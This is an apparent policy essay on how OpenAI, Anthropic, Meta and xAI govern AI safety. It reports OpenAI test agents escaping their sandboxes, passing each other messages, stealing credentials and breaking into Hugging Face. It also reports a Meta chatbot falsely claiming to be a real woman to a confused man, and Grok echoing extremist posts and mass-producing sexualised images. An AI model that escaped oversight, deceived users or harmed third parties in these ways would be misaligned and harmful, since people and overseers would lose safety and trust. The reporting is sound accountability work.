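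Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. OpenAI has since made the committee somewhat more independent. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping advanced AI under control, to its board and to the committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

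### What the committee has delayed

When the restructuring was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter would not say at the time whether the committee had ever used its power, according to the news agency UNB.

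He answered the question under oath in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that management had not pushed back. This is a much better result than the well-being council achieved with adult mode.

But Kolter gave no model names, dates or reasons in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes. The delays may have prevented serious harm, or lasted only a few days while somebody finished a test. There is no public record of the committee permanently stopping a launch. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the head of safety systems explained why, and the committee's role in the decision, if any, is unknown.

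It is also unclear what the committee thought of the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing the model without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

### The break-in of July 2026

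The committee's most serious test came from an internal OpenAI experiment, before any launch. The company was measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see everything they could do. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and each was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

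The agents found flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and accessed five customer datasets. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also copied some private data to a public page.

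OpenAI had several chances to stop the experiment. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach those who later led the response |
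| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to the agents | On-call staff decided the test could continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents crashed the software service | Security staff rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
| 10–13 July | Nothing, as far as is known, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in |

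Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A committee bound to ignore shareholders' interests ought to be the right place to take such a warning, but no public account shows that anyone took it there.

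The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it had the authority to intervene, but it seems not to have known enough to do so. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. OpenAI (2026), the company's first disclosure of the attack, mentions the committee only as overseeing the review and receiving briefings on the new controls. It is still unknown whether the committee had heard about the earlier alerts.

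Even a well-informed committee could hardly have acted on the night of 27 June, but it could have insisted beforehand that OpenAI monitor every such test. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company later concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

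### The cost to OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced security measures that add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune (2026). It said the measures were not a direct reaction to the break-in alone. On 7 August it had also slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, required the slowdown.

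So a written rule can hold back an important product. But OpenAI had never specified what safeguards a model with critical abilities would need, and had to work them out while Astra was on hold. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the committee asked for the slowdown, approved it or only heard about it.

The committee depends on OpenAI's employees for its information, so two staffing disputes are relevant. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October three former safety employees published a letter disputing the reasons for their dismissal. Members of the team had helped investigate the break-in (Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing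 of safety team members*). Outsiders can't yet judge who is right in either case, but employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to report bad news to a director.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the Foundation on 16 November 2026, so the body that was supposed to oversee the company must now defend its oversight in court. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling.

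No court has yet tested these allegations. Bonta relies on state law against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop the conduct. If the count of 80 incidents is right, it matters more to the committee than the penalties do, because a body that can halt a model needs to hear about every incident.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn investigators that focusing on the agents' behaviour could give OpenAI its defence. They are right that managers chose the test conditions and decided to resume. The agents' behaviour still matters, because anyone setting safer conditions has to know what the agents are likely to try.

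### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore sacrifice profit for safety but are not required to do so in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for neglecting the public purpose.

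Anthropic therefore added a second protection, which it described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in September 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and over time a majority of them. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruism charity; and Christiano, who has now joined OpenAI's committee. Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

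The trust chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority of the board.

The trust has no direct say over a launch. If the trustees objected to a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slow and drastic. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The supermajority required increases as the trust gains power, but Anthropic gave no percentages in its announcement. Requiring a supermajority should protect the trustees from one unhappy investor, but it would help much less in a revolt like the one at OpenAI, where nearly everyone with money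 at stake was on the same side.

There is no public case of the trust removing a director, or of its appointees blocking a model that management wanted to release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment was a company policy, separate from the trust. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

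This is a serious argument, because if the most careful developer paused, a less careful one could take the lead. But there were already competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. The trustees could not have prevented the change on their own, because the earlier policy required the board to consult the trust about amendments but not to get its agreement.

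On 18 November 2026 critics published a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic is unsafe but disagree about what it should do, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of which failing was the worst.

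Twelve days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay after all in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

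Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends heavily on the model behind it, but it suggests that delaying one training run does little to slow a company whose other research continues. Better security could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The pause on releases may cost Anthropic more, because it cannot charge customers for unreleased models.

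Amodei's announcement shows that a company can pause without a binding promise, but it leaves management free to decide when the pause ends. The critics' statement and Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public gave the company reason to look careful, and nothing public shows whether the trust or its appointees asked for the delay.

### The two bodies compared

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
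|---|---|---|
| Stated power | Can demand safeguards or halt a release | Elects a majority of directors, with no direct say over releases |
| Who can weaken it | The nonprofit's board, after warning California | A supermajority of shareholders |
| Known use | Two formal requests for delay, plus delays caused by requests for data | Choosing directors |
| Known conflict with revenue | None with a named product or a known cost | None |

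Both companies have accepted losses for the sake of safety or principle. OpenAI slowed Astra, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and was shut out of military contracting. But managers announced these decisions, and there is no evidence that they acted unwillingly. The committee's two delays are the only known cases in which either body may have made managers act differently. On that limited evidence, formal power has achieved more than advice did at OpenAI, but it has not yet visibly survived a dispute over a product the company badly wanted to sell.

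### How an unused veto can still work

The power to veto a product can change it even if the veto is never used. In the launch arithmetic above, a firm that counted a tenth of the harm made 7 units from a harmful feature, and refused a fix costing 4 because the fix would have left it with 5. Suppose a committee can block the unfixed version, which would leave the firm with nothing. If managers put the chance of a block at *q*, launching without the fix earns the firm 7 × (1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 5 once *q* exceeds two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. The managers then pay for the fix before the committee reviews the feature, and the committee approves it without having to record a veto.

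A committee that never objects because its members are timid or badly informed would have the same record. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to compare what the company released with the launch plan as it stood before the committee's members or staff first commented on it, including the proposed date, the safeguards and the expected revenue. Minutes or messages from the time might also show that managers added a safeguard because they expected the committee to demand it.

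For the break-in, the useful record would list every loss of control and the date the committee heard about it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish much of this in the first annual report required by the restructuring agreements, including when the committee used its authority and how it learned of incidents. OpenAI could publish the dates without technical details that would help an attacker.

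## Meta: approved chatbot rules and openly released Llama models

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, used both safeguards. Its staff reviewed the rules for its chatbots, and from 2023 it let outsiders download Llama, the family of language models it used to build the chatbots. In August 2025 journalists revealed that the rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Meta's reviewers had approved these rules, whereas reviewers at Axon and OpenAI had at least objected to the products that worried them.

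### What the rules allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. Anyone aged 13 or over could use the chatbots. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of the Reuters report, states that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

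Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that the standards allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Some of the sample replies to children described physical intimacy. A bot could admire the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, it also could not describe sexual actions to a child during role play. Meta had evidently considered which conversations with children to prohibit, and still permitted romantic ones.

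The rules also allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with quartz crystals, because no policy required information to be accurate. It could write a paragraph arguing that Black people were less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. But it had to refuse requests for naked pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. If asked for a topless picture of her, it could instead offer one of her holding an enormous fish.

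Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after the reporter's questions. He added that Meta's policies already prohibited sexual role play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the provisions that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to provide the revised document.

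If Stone is right that the passages contradicted Meta's policies, several departments approved them without noticing or correcting the mistake. The chief ethicist may never have read those pages, since approving a 200-page document does not require reading every example. But the review was a weak safeguard if it missed a rule about romance with children.

### Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke some years earlier and had recently become confused at times. In March 2025 he exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Users create most of the chatbot characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta had created this one. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and died three days later.

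The chat had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, appeared beside the character's picture, with the letters "AI" in smaller type below. Horwitz found nothing in the standards to stop a bot from claiming to be human or proposing a meeting. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still suggesting dates, this time to a reporter.

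Wongbandue's poor health contributed to what happened, and one death is not enough to tell how often such chatbots harm people. But the chatbot's false claim to be real mattered, because he had asked several times whether it was real, and his daughter thought an honest answer would probably have deterred him from going.

A rule against chatbots claiming to be human may have conflicted with Meta's interest in keeping users engaged, even though it looks easy enough for a firm with little concern for its users to adopt. Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to sustain use was to exploit people's desire to be seen and affirmed. If users stay longer with a character they half believe is real, such a rule would reduce the time they spend with Meta's chatbots.

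### The warnings before the rules came to light

Some of Meta's staff had objected to romantic chatbots long before the press did. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic characters under 18. The head of global safety, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block them.

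In March 2024 one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. The managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The same exchange included a reference to work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

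Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He pointed out that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit companions and that adults should not create underage companions for romance. The correction is fair, because Zuckerberg had sided with Sinha and Davis on the second point. The documents cited in the filing also contain only other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, and nothing he wrote himself. But Stone's defence concerns explicit conversations, not the milder romance with minors that the standards allowed.

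Two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Current and former employees said the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement, much as user-growth goals shaped ChatGPT. Meta did not comment on Zuckerberg's instructions. It had dissolved its Responsible AI division in late 2023, shortly before it released the companions.

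So Meta had ignored warnings too, but approving the rules also made the disputed behaviour normal. When managers overrule a warning, the disagreement remains, and a colleague can raise it again when new evidence arrives. Under an approved rule, a contractor who felt uneasy about a flirtatious reply to a 14-year-old could look it up, find that it was acceptable, and have no obvious reason to report it.

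### "Is this permitted?" and "Is this good for users?"

The standards marked the limit of what was tolerable and, by their own account, did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. This helps explain how sensible people could approve such a document, because a reviewer asked whether an answer is permitted looks for a rule against it and passes the answer if there is none. The table shows how asking reviewers a different question could have changed the result.

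| Chatbot's behaviour | Is this permitted? | Is this good for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk with a 14-year-old | Yes, within limits | No, it encourages a child to form a romantic attachment to a product |
| Quartz crystals for advanced cancer | Yes, since no rule required accuracy | No, the patient might delay treatment |
| Telling a confused man that it is a real woman | Yes, since no rule forbade it | No, he might act on it |
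| Romantic role play with an adult who knows it is AI | Yes | It depends on the person |

The first question is useful because contractors who judge large numbers of answers need rules they will all apply the same way, and they would often disagree about what is good for a stranger. The second question can also become patronising, as the last row suggests. A company could even answer it by pointing to engagement, on the theory that people return to what is good for them.

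These are reasons to keep fixed rules for everyday work, but the people who approve the rules can still ask the harder question. For each permission, they could write down why it serves particular users, such as a lonely 13-year-old or a man with memory problems. It would be difficult to write such a justification for romance with children. But reviewers may not be free to choose their question. If the chief executive thinks the chatbots are too cautious, a narrow question about what is permitted is much easier for everyone to accept.

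### What made Meta change the product

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. The passage on romance with children was still in the standards that August, when a reporter asked about it. Meta deleted it within about two weeks, then added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial began, it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version. Publicity and the lawsuit explain these changes much better than anything Meta's reviewers did.

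The trial was mostly about Facebook and Instagram. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and added $567 million, for a total of $942 million. That total does not measure the harm from chatbots, because they play a small part in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Biedscheid relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, in finding that the harm extended to sexualised conversations with chatbots.

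The ruling is more useful as evidence about Meta's product goal. Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these harmed teenagers. In a 2022 presentation, Meta's researchers had reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed signs of problematic use. Biedscheid also found that Meta's services had real value and that other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm.

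Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that a recommendation system gets better at whatever goal its developers set. Meta could have given more weight to well-being, or asked users more often what they truly valued. According to Fortune (2026), New Mexico had similarly asked that Meta's recommendation algorithms for minors optimise for "integrity" instead of engagement. Changing the goal would do more than adding a reviewer, because the product team would no longer be working against the review.

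Biedscheid ordered restrictions on the chatbots and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month on the platforms. But Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal. Meta said it remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

Later that month Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general for up to $18 billion over ten years. It accepted a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a block at night, and an independent auditor for five years. Meta (2026) called the terms a "new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Gioino (2026) reported that Torrez said the settlement lacked his state's direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations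 with minors. Torrez had an interest in praising his own result, but if he is right about the terms, the settlement would not stop Meta from reintroducing such conversations elsewhere. He was already drafting a state law on chatbots.

### The Llama licence

Meta kept its chatbot rules confidential while giving away its Llama models. It offered the first one to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for download by the public, including most businesses, and called it open source.

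The Open Source Initiative objected at once, because Meta's licence restricted who could use the model and for what. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The licence also forbade a list of harmful uses, and early versions barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other language models. In 2024, Meta did not license Llama 3.2's image-processing models to people or companies based in the European Union. Meta never published the full training data.

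Most of this made little difference to a small firm building a customer service bot. The 700 million threshold affected only a few giant competitors. The missing training data mattered more for safety, because researchers could not check what the model had learned from. Meta could hardly enforce its ban on harmful uses when people ran private copies. It could also change the terms, and in November 2024 it allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, although its usage policy ruled out military applications.

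### Zuckerberg's reasons for openness

In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its closed competitors. He repeated the familiar arguments that openness brings privacy, independence and closer scrutiny, and added that wide access would stop a few companies from holding all the power.

Zuckerberg was frank about the benefits to Meta. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outsiders adopted Llama, they would produce tools and improvements that Meta could use. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by sharing its designs for servers and data centres. Unlike OpenAI, it did not rely on selling access to models, so it gave up little revenue by releasing them.

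These are respectable reasons, and a safeguard is more likely to survive if it is also profitable. But the reasons depend on circumstances. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that openness would be a harder economic decision if the model itself became the product, and that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities made release irresponsible.

### Does openness reduce a company's power?

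In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West disputed the claim that open models spread power. They accepted that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But building a competitive model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and skilled labour, and publishing the weights provides none of these. A start-up that uses an open model may still rent its computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and reach its customers through platforms that other large technology companies control.

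They also argued that openness can strengthen a company. One example is PyTorch, a free AI development toolkit that began at Meta. When outsiders use the same tools as Meta, the company can adopt their improvements cheaply and hire people who already know its methods. Companies can also use open source's good reputation to argue for lighter regulation.

The best reply is that Llama let people do things they otherwise could not. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if Meta raises prices, changes its policy or goes out of business. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest Llama model into a passable assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. A few months later Andy Zou, Zico Kolter (who now chairs OpenAI's safety committee) and colleagues used Llama 2 and a model derived from the first Llama to find strings of text that overcame safeguards.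 The same strings often worked on hosted models such as ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers could not see.

Both sides are partly right, because they mean different kinds of independence. Llama's users did not need Meta's permission to run or study the current model. But very few of them could have built the next one, so they still relied on Meta to release it.

### Meta's turn towards closed models

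Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and many developers were disappointed. The company had advertised a high rank on a public chatbot leaderboard, but it had submitted a version tuned for conversation rather than the one it published. When the leaderboard's operators tested the published version, it ranked far lower. Open release worked as a safeguard here because outsiders could check an advertised result against the model that people actually received.

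Zuckerberg then set up a new laboratory to catch up with Meta's competitors. In July 2025 he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the laboratory launched its first model, Muse Spark, as a hosted service and did not release the weights. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly.

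Safety may have been part of the reason, but the commercial reasons had also changed. Meta was spending far more on AI, Llama had fallen behind, and competitors could learn from whatever Meta gave away. This was close to the situation Zuckerberg had described to Patel. Zuckerberg had never promised to release every model, but developers who had planned around Llama were left without a successor from Meta.

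People who already had Llama could keep it after Meta changed its mind about open release, whereas Google could dissolve its outside council and leave nothing behind. But old weights become less useful as a safeguard once the company moves its products to a new model, because examining Llama 4 reveals little about a chatbot that runs on Muse Spark.

### Could Llama have protected users of Meta's chatbots?

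Even while the chatbots ran on Llama, the published weights were only one part of the product. A researcher could have downloaded Llama and tested how readily it flirted or claimed to be human. But Big sis Billie also depended on its own instructions, Meta's rules for training chatbots, and the decision to put it among people's private messages. Releasing the weights did not let outsiders inspect any of these. It also gave them no control over Messenger, where Wongbandue met the chatbot, so the argument about market power applies here too.

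The people who exposed the problem did not need the model weights. Reporters talked to the chatbots and obtained the standards, Wongbandue's family shared his messages, and New Mexico got internal emails through a lawsuit. More testing of Llama might have produced better evidence that the models would flirt with children. But Meta's child safety staff had already warned about the danger of romantic chatbots, and management had chosen to allow them.

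Publishing the chatbot standards would probably have done more good than publishing the model. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* that such confidential documents are some of the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave. Several departments approved the rules with the passage about children included, but Meta deleted the passage soon after one reporter asked about it. If Meta's staff had expected parents to read the rules, they would have had a strong reason to remove it before approving them.

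Publishing the rules would have let people search them for gaps, but Meta could have withheld a few sensitive examples. Readers would still have needed to test the chatbots, as they do with a published system prompt.

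## Grok: published prompts, code and weights at xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in 2025. Grok has its own app and website, and also an account on X, where users can ask it in public to answer a question or alter a picture. xAI has published the kind of instructions that Meta kept confidential. Readers could find a worrying rule about images of young women in them, but the rule was still there in January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images by the million.

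### What xAI and X have published

| Material | Date | Licence | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's recommendation code | March 2023 | Open source | Trained weights, training data, advertising code |
| Grok-1 weights | March 2024 | Open source | Training data and training code |
| Grok's system prompts | From May 2025 | Free to read on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Some of the instructions in use |
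| Grok 2.5 weights | August 2025 | xAI's own, which bars using the model to train rival models | Training data and training code |
| X's new recommendation code | January 2026 | Open source | Trained weights and training data |

The recommendation code showed outsiders part of the network's product goal, which was to favour posts that provoked conversation. In 2023 Twitter scored each post by predicting how a user would react and giving each kind of reaction a fixed weight. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like, while a likely complaint to moderators counted heavily against a post. Without the trained weights, however, outsiders could not recreate anyone's feed.

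The two Grok models were old by the time xAI released their weights. Grok-1 was a text model that xAI had not yet trained for conversation, and Grok's users already had Grok 4 when xAI released Grok 2.5. Neither release included an image generator, so even someone who studied both models closely would not have predicted what Grok did with photographs.

The system prompts were much closer to the product in use. Anthropic was one of the few other large companies to publish theirs, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the prompts of their most advanced systems.

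### The South Africa replies of May 2025

xAI's first known embarrassment over a prompt came in February 2025, when Grok briefly avoided unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead, said that a rogue employee had told it to ignore sources accusing either man of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

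At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's account on X. In unrelated conversations, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white people in South Africa are being exterminated. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and said whoever made it had got around its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

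xAI did not name the employee or publish the altered text. Grok told users that its prompt had ordered it to accept the claim as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that a chatbot is an unreliable witness, since it may invent an explanation.

Users noticed the fault because Grok's replies were public. xAI published the prompts only afterwards, as part of the remedy. A public record of changes could help readers spot a similar alteration. But an employee who can bypass the review can also bypass the public record, unless every change appears there automatically.

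### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Critics pointed to the new line, and xAI soon deleted it. The Decoder covered the reversal in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

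Four days after the posts, xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. The company said old code, active for 16 hours, had added further instructions and made Grok echo extremist posts by users. These instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and required it to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, Grok had in some cases set aside its core values to make its replies engaging.

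Willison found that the text about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. He urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job". If xAI's explanation was right, people who relied on the public record had blamed the wrong line or, at best, identified only part of the cause, and they had no way to discover the rest until xAI told them.

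### A rule that anyone could read

The prompts revealed more about how Grok was told to handle images of children. In early January 2026, Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* examined the safety rules on xAI's public GitHub page. The rules took priority over all other instructions and forbade helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, and that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage". They placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes.

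xAI had given its reasons the previous August. It said that malicious intent is hard to tell from curiosity, and that Grok could refuse requests with a clear criminal purpose without blocking curious users. People do often call adult women girls, and a chatbot that refused whenever it saw the word would frustrate many harmless users.

Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab tests AI products for safety, told Belanger that users can easily hide their intent. Even an innocent request might produce a sexualised image of a child if Grok had learned to associate certain situations with young-looking people in revealing clothes. He recommended separate systems to check both the request and the finished picture. Georges sells such services, but his argument is sound, because checking the finished picture does not depend on knowing the user's intent.

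Georges admitted that he did not know what checks xAI already had. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems either. The prompts also did not show how many people worked on safety. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post.

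xAI had last updated the rules two months before Belanger read them. They were therefore public before December, when the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images.

### Millions of images

Requests for Grok to undress people in photographs spread on X in late December. They multiplied after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

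Researchers could measure the problem quickly because Grok posted its pictures publicly. On 5 January the non-profit AI Forensics published the first of the three estimates below, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published theirs on 22 January.

| Source | Images examined | Finding |
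|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, from late December and 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 posted from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or about 1.8 million images in nine days |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children |

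All three estimates relied on AI to sort the pictures. The Times used one model to find women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the estimates shows how many of the people were real or had not consented, although many users plainly asked Grok to alter photographs of other people.

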